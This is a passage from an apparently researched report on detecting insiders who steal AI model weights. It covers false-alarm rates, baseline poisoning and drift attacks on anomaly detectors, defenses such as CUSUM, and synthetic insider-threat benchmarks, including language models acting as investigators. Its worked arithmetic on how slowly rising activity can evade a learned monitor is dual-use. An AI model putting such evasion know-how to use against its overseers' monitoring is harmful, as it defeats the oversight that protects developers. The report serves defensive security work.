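Erbacher found that some papers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of harmless cases flagged, others the share of alerts that are false, and others the share of attacks missed. For the loose detector, these shares are 1%, 99.7% and 20%.

Counting people instead of alerts changes the results again. If the loose detector's false alerts fall at random, an honest employee has only an 8% chance of getting through 250 days without one. The detector flags about 1,840 of the 1,999 honest employees at least once, so a list of everyone flagged during the year barely narrows the search. The better detector flags about 49 honest employees as well as the thief, for a precision of 2% by person. Its precision by alert was 24% because the thief alone accounted for 16 of its 66 alerts.

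That concentration of alerts means a detector that performs poorly day by day can work well over a year. With the loose detector, an honest employee averages 2.5 alerts a year, while the thief triggers about 16 during the theft alone. If investigators open a case only when someone reaches ten alerts in a year, they will almost certainly investigate the thief and, on average, only one honest employee every two years.

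This depends on false alerts being spread evenly over the staff, which is unlikely because some people's work is irregular all year. If the 5,000 false alerts came from 200 such people, at 25 each, all 200 would pass the ten-alert mark and precision would fall to 0.5%. Waiting also gives the thief time. He would reach ten alerts after about 12 or 13 active days, and by then he might already have taken much of the material.

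Recall per person depends on a similar assumption. If each day is an independent chance to catch the thief, a detector with 5% recall per day has a 64% chance of flagging him at least once in 20 days. If his method keeps him below the threshold every day, the chance stays close to zero however long he continues.

### Whether a few true alerts justify many false ones

Some security researchers accept many false alerts in order to catch attackers. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse tools already installed on a computer. The detector produced far more false positives than expected, but the paper concludes that it is better to have analysts sift through them than to risk missing a real attack.

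Ulvila and Gaffney turn this judgment into a calculation. Let C be the cost of ignoring a real intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. If an alert has probability q of being real, ignoring it costs q × C on average, and responding costs 1 − q. Responding therefore costs less on average when q is greater than 1 / (1 + C). With a cost ratio of 500, that threshold is about 0.2%, and the loose detector's alerts are just above it at 0.3%.

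A stricter threshold can still be best when the cost ratio is high. Ulvila and Gaffney apply their method to a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were attacks. At a ratio of 500, the best setting for one detector caught 72% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.015%. About three in four of its alarms would have been false, a tolerable share and far below the loose detector's 99.7%.

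For model weights, reading many false alerts looks worth the money at first. Greitzer and Ferryman put the annual cost of an investigator at $250,000, or about $125 an hour. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, reviewing 5,000 alerts a year takes 417 hours and costs about $52,000. Alerts about authorized access probably take longer, because investigators have to check approvals and talk to managers. At two hours per alert, the company needs five investigators, who cost $1.25 million a year. If a theft would cost the company $100 million and one happens every ten years, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the investigators cover their cost by preventing an eighth of it.

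The 80% recall in the table doesn't allow for the effect of constant false alarms on analysts. An analyst who has closed 300 harmless cases in a row may close the real one just as quickly. Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because he knew of no experiments on the question in computer security.

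It also leaves out the harm to people under suspicion. The National Research Council cites an official review which found that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, and morale suffered badly. An alert that an analyst closes in five minutes does far less damage, but an open investigation might do as much. The Council advised against putting much trust in a single cost-benefit figure, because the estimates are weak and there is no scientific basis for weighing morale against a small extra chance of catching a spy.

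The reply also assumes that an investigation can tell a true alert from a false one. The Council notes that when doctors screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, either the test is much more accurate than the polygraph or a better follow-up test exists. An investigator has a good follow-up test if the checkpoint went to an unknown server without a manager's approval. But if the thief's job includes copying the checkpoint, his manager will confirm that the work is legitimate, and the investigator will probably close the case. If investigators recognized such a thief only one time in 20, they would prevent about $500,000 of expected loss a year at a cost of $1.25 million.

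## Slow drift: how gradual change can move a learned baseline

A detector's recall and false positive rate change after a company installs it. The baseline shifts as people's work changes, so the same activity can raise an alert in March but not in June. Most of this drift is ordinary. But the person being monitored also produces the data the software learns from, and could shape it on purpose, which researchers call poisoning.

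### Why a baseline has to keep learning

Researchers change projects, move between teams and work longer hours before deadlines. If the software never updated its picture of them, it would soon be comparing each person with a job they no longer do. One common solution is a moving average that gives recent days more weight. For example, the software might update a researcher's daily reading volume like this:

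new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × today's value

Each new day makes up 5% of the baseline, and a day's influence halves about every 13.5 working days. Suppose the software raises an alert when a day's volume passes 1.5 times the baseline. A researcher who averages 40 gigabytes a day joins a new project and starts reading 120. On her first day she reads twice the limit of 60 gigabytes. The baseline rises to 44 the next day and keeps rising, but she triggers an alert on each of the first 14 working days before the limit passes 120.

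An engineer might prefer to leave flagged days out of the baseline, because a single day of 1,000 gigabytes would otherwise raise a baseline of 40 gigabytes to 88 and make another sudden theft look less unusual. But then the honest researcher's baseline also stays at 40 gigabytes, and she triggers an alert every day until an analyst steps in.

### How far small increases can move a moving average

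Leaving out flagged days doesn't prevent drift by someone whose activity stays just under the threshold, because the software accepts those days as normal and learns from them. At 1.5 times the baseline B, the update gives

0.95 × B + 0.05 × 1.5 × B = 1.025 × B

The baseline can therefore rise by up to 2.5% a day. Because the alert limit rises with it, the growth compounds. At that rate, the baseline doubles in 28 working days and reaches ten times its starting value in about 93, or a little over four months. More generally, if each day makes up a share a of the baseline and the alert limit is k times the baseline, the maximum daily growth is a × (k − 1).

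This is a worst case for the defender. An employee probably doesn't know the threshold, and real work varies enough that some days would exceed it by accident, but a company can't rely on either.

A fixed ceiling stops the compounding. Suppose the company stores the researcher's original baseline of 40 gigabytes a day as a fixed reference and also raises an alert on any day above twice that figure. Activity that avoids an alert can't exceed 80 gigabytes a day, so the moving baseline can approach 80 but never pass it. The ceiling limits only the daily rate, however, so an excess of 40 gigabytes a day above the reference still adds up to a terabyte in 25 days.

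Drift matters only when a thief wants to do more than his job already involves. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, separates attacks that interfere with a learning system's training from attempts to get past a detector that has already learned. A fine-tuner who copies checkpoints as part of his job has no need to interfere with the detector's training. A long series of transfers, such as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding's periodic uploads over about a year, is not evidence that anyone meant to shift a baseline.

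### Bounds on how far an attacker can move a detector

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) gives the most complete mathematical treatment of slow drift. It studies a simple detector that represents each observation as a point, with one dimension for each measurement. The detector averages n training points to find their center and raises an alert if a new point lies more than a fixed distance r from that center. The region it accepts as normal is therefore a sphere of radius r.

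The detector learns continuously, but only from points inside the sphere. Each accepted point moves the center slightly. The attacker wants to move the sphere until it covers a target that now lies outside it. He can add new points but can't alter old ones. Kloft and Laskov assume that he knows the algorithm and its current state, because a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret. They also assume that the detector started with clean data.

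The displacement D measures the attacker's progress as the distance the center has moved toward the target, in units of the radius. He gains the most from any one point by placing it on the sphere's edge in the direction of the target. How quickly those gains add up depends on what the detector does with old data.

Nelson and Joseph had analyzed a detector that never forgets in 2006, and reached an encouraging result. After i attack points,

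D ≤ ln(1 + i / n)

Each new point counts for less as the history grows, so the number of attack points needed rises exponentially with the distance the center has to move. If the detector starts with 100 points, moving the center by one radius takes at least 172 attack points, and moving it by five radii takes at least 14,741.

A detector that averages a user's entire history also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes in behavior. If the researcher has 1,000 working days of history at 40 gigabytes a day and her reading triples, her average takes another 1,000 days to reach 80 gigabytes, the level at which her alerts stop. Practical systems therefore give old data less weight or discard it.

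For a detector that keeps a fixed number of points, the bound is much weaker:

D = i / n

With a window of 100 points, moving the center by five radii takes only 500 attack points. This figure is exact when each new point replaces a copy of the current average, and holds on average when it replaces a random old point. Discarding the oldest point gives the attacker much the same opportunity. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point closest to the new one, which might preserve variety in the data. In simulations with 100 starting points, the center's movement still grew linearly with the number of attack points. With many measurements per point, the center moved even faster than when each new point replaced a copy of the average.

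### What other people's data and a false-alarm cap add

Those results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If he supplies only a share ν, harmless points keep pulling the center back toward its original position. The average change in D with each new point is

(ν − (1 − ν) × D) / n

The first term is the attacker's push, and the second is the pull from everyone else, which strengthens as the center moves away. They balance at

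D = ν / (1 − ν)

and on average the center never gets past that point, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the center by about 0.05 radii. With 20% he can move it by 0.25, and with half by a full radius. To move it by five radii he would need 83%.

The balance can fail if the shifted sphere begins to exclude harmless points. The detector stops learning from them, so the attacker's share of the accepted data grows and the center moves faster. Those rejected points also cause false alarms, which gives the defender a warning. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the false positive rate. If the rate passes the cap, the system returns to a safe earlier state. The bound on the average displacement becomes

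D ≤ (ν + α × (1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν) × (1 − α))

If the attacker controls 5% of the data and the cap is 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts every harmless point. The cap keeps the earlier guarantee nearly intact under a more realistic assumption.

Both bounds depend on harmless data staying centered in the same place. That is a strong assumption for a research group, where a new model can change everyone's work in the same week. If colleagues' activity rises too, it no longer pulls the average back.

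Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web traffic recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 requests and generated 69 attacks from 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make vulnerable software run harmful code. An attacker who controlled all the new data had to replace between 2% and 35% of the 250 training points before the detector accepted the exploit.

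With limited control, the calculated minimum share of traffic needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the exploit. Simulations of the easiest and hardest cases agreed closely with these figures. For the easiest exploit, the attack failed with 4.5% of the traffic but succeeded with 6%. For the hardest, it failed with 14% but succeeded with 16%.

The detector began with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a cap of 0.5% on that rate was high enough not to disrupt normal operation. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably, and then letting the detector learn from it.

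The experiment supports the mathematics well, but its targets were close to normal traffic. Even the farthest exploit lay only 0.18 radii beyond the edge of the sphere. A tenfold increase in a researcher's reading would usually lie much farther outside it.

### When one person supplies the whole baseline

A personal baseline is the case where ν equals 1. No colleague's data pulls the average back, and ν / (1 − ν) has no finite value, so the bound no longer applies. Only the linear result for a detector with a fixed window still holds.

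The moving average with a 5% weight behaves like a window of 20 days. If the researcher's alert margin stayed fixed at 20 gigabytes above her baseline, the baseline could rise by one gigabyte a day and would take 360 working days to go from 40 to 400. The same rise took only 93 working days in the earlier example because the margin was half the baseline and grew with it. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed partly for this reason, warning that attackers could also poison a learned radius. Many UEBA scores learn their margin because they divide by the person's own standard deviation.

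The false-alarm cap is also much less useful when each user has a separate baseline. In a shared model, an attacker who moves the center far enough makes the system flag his colleagues, and somebody may notice the extra alerts. A rogue employee who shifts only his own baseline causes no alerts for anyone else.

A stolen account's baseline is harder to shift if the real owner keeps working, because the outsider supplies only part of the data. If the outsider's activity makes up 20% of the accepted events and the owner's habits stay the same, he can move the center by at most 0.25 radii on average. This limit doesn't apply if the owner is on leave, because the outsider then supplies all the data.

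Some systems, such as Google's Facade, use features built from access history to judge a file partly by who has opened it before. This raises the related question of how much of that history one person can create.

### An experiment with gradual poisoning

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines gradual poisoning of a detector for large networks. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns of variation in a set of measurements. On Abilene, a US research network, four patterns captured most of the variation in traffic. The detector subtracted the part of each new measurement that these patterns explained and raised an alert if too much was left.

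Network traffic changes over time, so earlier users of the method retrained it regularly, for example weekly. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the detector was retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, excluding any anomalies it had found. Their attacker planned to flood a victim with traffic, and first added harmless extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route so that PCA would treat large swings there as one of the network's normal patterns.

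The researchers compared three attackers with different amounts of information. One knew nothing about existing traffic, one knew the current volume on the link he controlled, and one knew all traffic on the network, including future levels. The third attacker was unrealistic and was included to find the limits of the method. Small amounts of chaff were enough to compromise the detector, and with moderate amounts its performance began to approach random guessing.

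In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker added a little more chaff each week for several weeks. This took longer than the faster methods but raised the share of missed attacks just as high with far less chaff, and the small weekly changes were less likely to draw attention. Removing anomalies each week didn't stop the attack, because the detector tested each week's additions against a model that the previous week's additions had already altered.

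Their defense replaced variance, which a few extreme values can greatly increase, with a measure based on medians. The median of a list stays the same if its largest value becomes a hundred times larger. They also changed the formula for the alert threshold, because the unexplained traffic had more extreme values than the original formula assumed. Poisoning had little effect on the new model, and without poisoning the model performed about as well as ordinary PCA.

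For UEBA, this approach suits peer groups better than personal baselines. A median resists bad data as long as most of the data is good. In a personal baseline, one employee supplies every value, so the median will rise once he has kept his activity higher for more than half the window.

### How little of this evidence comes from insiders

The experiments by Kloft and Laskov and by Rubinstein and colleagues used network traffic. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, examined poisoning of neural-network detectors for industrial control systems. Insider-threat research from 2024 to 2026 seems to contain few tests, if any, in which an employee deliberately shifts a learned baseline.

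*HBEE* (2026) comes fairly close to testing drift. In this simulation, language models play the members of an organization, including an insider who secretly removes data over 100 time steps. In one condition, the insider is told to be cautious, restrained and unremarkable. But it doesn't know how the monitoring works and has no way to manipulate its UEBA scores, so the simulation tests discretion rather than drift.

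*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) uses the kind of moving average described earlier to track each user's logins and downloads. It also compares each user's data exports with those of people in similar roles, and lowers the risk score of behavior that follows a regular pattern. Lowering the score should reduce false alarms from routine jobs, but it might also reduce alarms about an insider who steals data on a regular schedule. The framework's evaluation measures include precision, recall and time to detection, none of which shows how far a user could move the average.

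In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested whether detectors notice gradual change in the sensor readings of simulated robots. Software agents controlled four kinds of robot, and a separate model predicted what each agent would sense next. Hong began distorting the readings 300 steps into each 1,000-step run and checked whether the prediction errors set off an alarm. The detectors compared those errors with a fixed record from before the distortion, so the experiment didn't test a baseline that continues to learn.

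When the distortion grew steadily, detection rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100% as the growth rate increased. For one robot body, the growth rate at which this rise occurred varied more than tenfold with the detector's settings. A second body fell over before any detector raised an alarm. For a third, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of cases even when there was almost no distortion.

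No detector flagged distortion that rose and fell in a regular cycle, which Hong attributes to positive and negative errors canceling out. However, the comparison with steady distortion is uneven, because at the same setting steady distortion could grow to about 700 times the cyclical peak by the end of a run. The results apply to drift monitors in simulated control agents and do not provide a detection rate that a company could expect for its staff.

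### What each defense costs in false alarms

Because there is so little direct evidence, the invented researcher is still useful for comparing defenses. The table assumes her baseline starts at 40 gigabytes a day. The middle column shows how far her activity could rise without an alert, and the last column shows what happens if she moves for legitimate reasons to a project that needs 120 gigabytes a day.

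| Defense | Deliberate rise | Alerts after an honest move to 120 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, 5% weight | Tenfold in 93 days | 14 |
| Moving average, 1% weight | Tenfold in 462 days | 69 |
| 5% weight, learning delayed by 30 days | Tenfold in about 296 days | 44 |
| 5% weight, ceiling at twice a frozen reference | Stops at twofold | One a day until someone changes the reference |
| Limit at 1.5 times the average of colleagues who read 40 | Stops at 1.5 times | One a day while the project lasts |
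| Absolute limit of 700 gigabytes | Stops at 17.5 times | None |

Slower learning and delayed learning both make the baseline take longer to rise, and both add false alerts in nearly the same proportion. In each of the first three rows, the number of days the baseline takes to rise tenfold is between six and seven times the number of alerts the honest researcher triggers. If 200 of a company's 2,000 employees make a similar move each year, changing the weight from 5% to 1% raises the number of alerts from 2,800 to 13,800 a year.

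Delaying baseline updates also lets analysts who discover a theft discard recent data before it enters the baseline. Kloft and Laskov suggest a 24-hour cache, which would give analysts a day to do this. The cache helps little against a patient thief whose activity never looks suspicious enough to discard.

A frozen reference stops the drift completely, but it becomes outdated. If analysts approve a new reference on the first day of each honest move, 200 moves a year produce 200 alerts. If nobody updates the references until the end of the year, and the moves are spread evenly, they produce about 25,000. Automatic updates would avoid that work but let the drift resume. With a ceiling at twice the reference and an update every quarter, the permitted level could rise sixteenfold in a year.

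It is safer to change the reference only when a separate record shows a reason, such as a new project assignment. Someone also has to check the period used to set it, given Gartner's earlier warning that a baseline will include any theft already under way.

Peer baselines limit how much each person can influence the alert threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 times the average for a team of 20, including the employee, and the other 19 each read 40 gigabytes a day. He could then read about 62 gigabytes a day without triggering an alert. In a team of two he could reach 120, because he is half the team. Leaving him out of the average sets the threshold at 60 in both cases.

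The false alarms come from people whose jobs differ from their peers'. If 2% of the 2,000 employees regularly read more than 1.5 times their group's average for legitimate reasons, they trigger 40 alerts a day, or 10,000 in a working year. A peer average also rises when the whole team gets busier, which prevents many false alarms but lets a thief on that team read more without triggering an alert.

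Cumulative-change tests look for small increases that persist. The best-known, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

new total = old total + today's value − reference − allowance

The total never goes below zero, and the system raises an alert when the total passes a set limit. Suppose the reference is 40 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 10, the allowance is 5 and the limit is 50. The compounding rise described earlier begins with days of about 60, 61.5, 63 and 65 gigabytes. None of these days would trigger the original rule, but the running total passes 50 on the fourth day.

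If daily volumes were independent and followed a normal curve, a standard approximation would give one false alarm per person about every 930 working days, or roughly 540 a year for 2,000 people. Actual work would produce more false alarms, because a busy month raises the total just as a theft would. A legitimate increase to 120 gigabytes triggers an alert on the first day.

CUSUM also needs a frozen reference to guarantee a limit on the total. With these settings, nobody could read more than 1,300 gigabytes above the reference in 250 days without an alert. That is far less than a moving average alone would allow, but still more than a one-terabyte checkpoint. Lowering the allowance would tighten the limit but cause more false alarms from small changes in workload.

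An absolute limit isn't learned from anyone's behavior, so no one can shift it gradually, but the right number is hard to choose. The evaluator from the first example reads an average of 400 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 150. If his volumes followed a normal curve, a limit of 500 would flag him on about one day in four. Raising it to 700 would reduce that to about six days a year, but the researcher who normally reads 40 could then read up to 700 without being flagged.

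Separate limits for each role would help, as long as staff can't change roles without review. Limits also work better on outgoing data than on reading, since an evaluator who needs to read hundreds of gigabytes may need to send out only a few megabytes of results. A low cap on the total output of a research environment, which RAND has proposed, would therefore interrupt much less honest work than the same cap on reading.

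## Experiments with planted insiders

A company can't calculate its monitoring's recall from its own records, because it doesn't know about the thefts it missed. Researchers solve this problem by planting insiders and keeping a record of everything they do. Some generate logs for an entire fictional company, including its insiders. Others have a red team, a group that plays the attackers, simulate thefts on a working network while employees work as usual.

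### How Carnegie Mellon generated the CERT logs

The most widely used synthetic logs are the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, named after a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They grew out of Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a DARPA research program on insider threats. In *Bridging the Gap* (2013), Glasser and Lindauer explained that using real corporate records raised legal, ethical and business problems even with the names removed, so they simulated the logs that sensors on every workstation in a large organization might collect over 500 days.

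The generator first creates a population of employees and links them by department, project and friendship. Each employee gets computers, files, topics of interest, fixed personality traits and a level of job satisfaction that can change. The generator uses these hidden values to produce the visible records. For example, if an employee's friends are laid off, her job satisfaction drops, she becomes less punctual, and her logon times shift. Early versions filled emails and web pages with words drawn from Wikipedia articles on the employee's topics, and later versions used whole sentences.

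Counterintelligence experts helped develop the insiders' stories. In one, after layoffs shrink a group, an angry employee who kept their job uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain. In the logs, the coworkers' records end, the employee's hours become irregular and the documents go to Dropbox. UEBA is well suited to this case because the thief's habits change before the theft and the upload is visible.

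Release 4.2 simulates 1,000 users, 70 of whom are insiders. It contains about 32.8 million events, of which about 7,300, or roughly one in 4,500, are malicious. Insiders make up 7% of the users, which is 140 times the higher of the two shares that Greitzer and Ferryman considered plausible for a real workforce.

### Recent results on the CERT data

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* uses 501 days of logs from 252 users in release 4.2, divided into 76,622 user-days, 966 of them malicious. It compares a baseline of rules and thresholds with a version that adds an "evidence gate." In the framework's general design, the gate confirms an alert only if the risk score passes the user's threshold, at least two kinds of evidence support the alert, and their combined weight is at least 2.5.

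With the gate, false positives fell from 79.72 to 6.32 a day. Counted by person, precision rose from 32.6% to 57.6%, while recall fell from 100% to 81.4%. The table converts the published rates into numbers of people, assuming the 252 users include all 70 insiders. Isolation Forest is a standard anomaly detector that flags records that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest.

| Detector | False positives a day | Insiders found, of 70 | Honest users flagged, of 182 | Precision by person |
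|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules and thresholds | 79.72 | 70 | 145 | 32.6% |
| Isolation Forest | 15.08 | 63 | 74 | 46.0% |
| Evidence gate, email only | 0.70 | 42 | 56 | 42.9% |
| Evidence gate, all evidence | 6.32 | 57 | 42 | 57.6% |

The reduction in false positives is less impressive because the baseline was poor. On an average day, the baseline flagged more than half of the roughly 150 harmless user-days. Isolation Forest, an off-the-shelf method, removed four-fifths of those false positives and still found 63 insiders. The gate removed more but missed 13 insiders whom the baseline found.

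Even the best precision in the table depends on insiders making up 28% of the subset, which is unrealistically high. The full evidence gate wrongly flagged 23% of honest users. At that rate, it would flag about 460 honest employees in a company of 2,000 people with one thief.

The results by user-day are much weaker. Researchers often summarize a detector with its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

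F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The full evidence gate scores 0.675 when results are counted by person, but only 0.088 when they are counted by user-day. The user-day score and the number of false positives together imply a precision of about 6% and a recall of about 20%. An insider in this dataset is active on about 14 days, which gives a detector far more chances to identify the person than it would have with a thief who needs only one evening to copy a checkpoint.

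For a company with few investigators, the email-only version might be more useful than the full one. It raised about one alert a day, 22.5% of its alerts were correct when counted by user-day, and it found 42 of the 70 insiders. But it could miss a researcher who copies weights to a server and sends no email about it.

The framework performed much better in its creators' own simulation of 42 employees, eight of them malicious, than on CERT. In that simulation, the evidence gate reached 97.3% precision and 83.8% recall by person, averaged over ten runs. The paper presents CERT as a check against real enterprise data, but CERT is also synthetic. The lower precision on CERT suggests how much a score can depend on which simulation produced the data.

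Waiting for more evidence also delays detection. In runs of 240 steps, the system confirmed an insider an average of 53 steps after the first malicious act, compared with 16 steps for a similar version without the gate. Adding a module that analyzes email raised recall to 90% and eliminated false positives, but the average delay grew to 83 steps. The longest delay for that version averaged 256 steps, which is longer than the runs, so its timing figures need checking.

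The threshold also varies by role. At the start of a run, an ordinary employee's risk score must exceed 4.24 to trigger an alert, and an administrator's must exceed 5.44. The higher threshold should reduce false alarms about administrators, who routinely handle sensitive systems, but it also lets a thief with a privileged job behave more suspiciously before triggering an alert.

Some other recent scores are much higher. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Song and colleagues, who trained a language model on written descriptions of user behavior and reached an F1 of 0.894 on release 6.2. Also in 2025, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin reported 96.61% accuracy on several releases combined, using a model that processes each user's activity as a sequence. These scores can't be ranked against the evidence gate's because the studies used different releases and measures.

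Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such results carry over to different data. They used language models to simulate employees at technology, finance and medical organizations, and included 15 types of insider attack. According to Flynt, existing detection methods averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on the new logs. CERT scores this close to 1 make it hard to tell which detector is better, and they didn't carry over even to another simulation.

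### Why high scores on synthetic logs mislead

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the easiest measure to misread. In the subset with 76,622 user-days, a program that never raised an alert would be correct on 98.7% of them but catch no insiders. Readers can learn very little from an accuracy of 96.61% unless the researchers also report recall and the false positive rate.

Randomly splitting data between training and testing causes a less obvious problem. Many detectors learn from labeled examples, and researchers test them on examples held back from training. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of user-days to training, the chance that none of an insider's 14 malicious days ends up in the training data is less than one in a billion. The detector has then been trained on nearly every insider in the test, and may recognize a particular person's habits rather than theft.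 A fairer test would put all of a person's days in either the training or the test data and train only on dates before the test period, since a company has to detect people it has never caught before.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* includes a small demonstration with suspicious emails. The researchers generated 2,000 messages from templates, 300 of them suspicious, and trained a classifier on part of the collection. Its F1 was 1.000 when they split the messages at random and 0.974 when they kept each family of templates entirely in either the training or the test set. The drop is small, but the messages are all artificial and resemble each other even across families.

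An earlier version of that classifier was trained on emails from the energy company Enron. At the threshold that had worked best on those emails, it flagged none of the 2,000 new messages, and at a much lower threshold it flagged all of them. A company that buys a detector because of its benchmark score could see it fail in the same way from the first day of use.

Researchers also rebalance the data, because a detector has trouble learning from a handful of thefts among thousands of ordinary days. They may copy malicious examples or discard harmless ones until the two groups are similar in size. This is reasonable in training, but it inflates the score if the test data are rebalanced too. For example, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92 on test data that are half malicious. When only 1.26% of user-days are malicious, as in the CERT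 data, its precision is 19% and its F1 is 0.31. Copying examples before splitting the data is worse, because copies of the same theft can then appear in both the training and test sets.

Careful testing can fix all these faults, but it can't make simulated employees behave like real ones. Glasser and Lindauer warned that synthetic data are realistic only in the respects their designers specified and tested. Because they had no comparable real records, they chose most of the generator's settings by judgment. They added some inconsistencies, but their logs were still "far more consistent" than the real data ADAMS later used. Any departure from routine is easier to detect when ordinary employees behave this regularly.

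Two hypotheses about USB drives illustrate the limits of synthetic logs. The logs can show whether a detector finds the 0.1% of users who use removable drives most often, but not whether those users are more likely to be malicious, because the logs' designers decided that when they wrote the insiders' behavior. At best, a good score means that the detector finds threats when normal and malicious behavior match the designers' ideas of them.

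The dataset's creators also wrote each threat individually, which limited the number of distinct ones. Seventy insiders acting out a few stories vary much less than seventy unrelated thieves would. For future work, the creators recommended modeling normal activity on real records and, if possible, basing the threats on logs of actual insider cases, though they thought such logs were rare or nonexistent.

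### Language models as investigators in OrgForge-IT

Flynt designed OrgForge-IT for a newer kind of detector, a language model that reads the logs and decides whom to suspect. A language model asked to invent a whole company might contradict itself, for example by putting an incident at 3 a.m. in a chat message and at 9 a.m. in a support ticket. To prevent this, a conventional program controls all the facts of the simulation, and language models write only the text of messages and emails.

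The benchmark covers 51 simulated days and contains 2,904 records, of which 106 show threat activity. It has three insiders:

- Jordan is careless and puts passwords or access keys into shared code.
- Tasha is disgruntled. She reads other departments' tickets and logs in at odd hours.
- Jax is malicious. He collects files, emails data to a personal account and tricks a colleague, Chris, over the phone.

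To catch some of this activity, a detector must connect records that look harmless separately. Jax copies files to his own machine one day, compresses them the next and moves the archive to a cloud folder the day after. He also calls Chris, and within 25 minutes somebody logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. The login appears under Chris's name, so an investigator who examines only Jax's records will miss it. Other suspicious logins stand out because no work follows them.

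Flynt tested ten language models in March 2026. Each model first screened the records in seven-day windows and escalated anyone who showed at least two signs of a threat. It then read the full history of each escalated employee and gave a verdict. The main scores exclude Jordan because his carelessness leaves only one kind of sign, so the two-sign rule would always miss him. A separate scan for exposed passwords and keys covers cases like his.

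All ten models identified Tasha and Jax, and reconstructed the three-day collection of files and the connection between the phone call and the login. But eight also named Chris as a suspect. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him. They noticed that the strange session used a Mac and a one-time code, while Chris normally used a phone and approved logins by push notification. He had also been working normally on the same day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted his normal logins but still considered him suspicious.

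This finding is useful for stolen accounts at an AI developer because a detector can correctly flag an account's strange behavior and still lead investigators to the wrong person. If they suspend and question the account's owner, the outsider may have time to move to another account.

The models differed most in how many innocent people they escalated. During a period before the threats began, most models escalated one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B escalated 39. Its final verdicts were still as accurate as those of seven other models, because its second stage cleared nearly everyone the first stage had wrongly escalated. A company that looked only at the verdicts would overlook the work of investigating most of its staff.

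The results are too few to rank the models reliably. They all come from one simulated company with two scored insiders. The leading pair scored an F1 of 1.0 and the others scored 0.80, a difference that comes entirely from Chris.

The records also make parts of the investigation easier than they would be in practice. The archive's transfer record includes the date copying began, and the suspicious login is linked to the earlier phone call. Real storage and login systems wouldn't normally supply either link. The benchmark therefore shows that language models can interpret evidence that is already connected, but it is weaker evidence that they can find the connections in raw logs.

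Jax's assigned behaviors also included copying an unusual number of code repositories, the closest of them to stealing an AI developer's research. None of the ten models correctly cited it. The simulation triggers behaviors at random, so there may have been few instances, but a benchmark for AI developers would need to test this behavior much more thoroughly.

### Planting insiders among real employees

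Using real records avoids the problem of simulated staff who behave too regularly, but planted activity can still stand out for reasons unrelated to insider threat. Greitzer and Ferryman describe an experiment on emails from 167 people at an unnamed organization. The researchers added writing by six notorious figures, including the CIA double agent Aldrich Ames, the eighteenth-century traitor Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler, and used word choice to estimate each person's personality. The six highest neuroticism scores all belonged to the added figures.

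The apparently excellent result may partly reflect differences between the texts other than personality. Arnold's prose would stand out in any modern inbox, whatever his personality, and the sample from the Russian agent Anna Chapman was only 82 words long. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge the differences in format, period and culture, and present the experiment mainly to demonstrate the method. A planted theft of model weights could have the same flaw if the red team used a new account or an unfamiliar machine.

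Real records may also contain insiders whom nobody has identified, so a few alerts that researchers count as false could be true.

### ELICIT's trial on a corporate network

The best-documented early trial avoided many of these problems by having red-team members use their own accounts on their employer's network. In *ELICIT*, Maloof and Stephens (2007) tried to detect employees who stay within their permissions but look at information their work doesn't require, which security agencies call a breach of need-to-know. One of their examples was Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst whom the FBI accused of taking 101 classified documents about the Philippines, a subject outside his assignments.

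The researchers recorded 284 days of internal network traffic and converted it into more than 91 million events involving over 3,900 users. The events included reading, searching, printing and moving files. Initially, 83% of the events had no user's name attached, so the team inferred the user from other activity on the same machine at about the same time. In a check of 100 such events, the method agreed with two network engineers on 99.

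ELICIT then ran 76 small detectors, each based on a specific idea about how insiders behave. One looked for 13 sensitive search terms, such as "proprietary." Another looked for people who used printers on a different floor from their office, perhaps to keep colleagues from seeing the pages. In a six-week sample, employees sent about 95% of documents to printers on their own floor. A third looked for people who opened many files belonging to colleagues outside their department, projects and email contacts.

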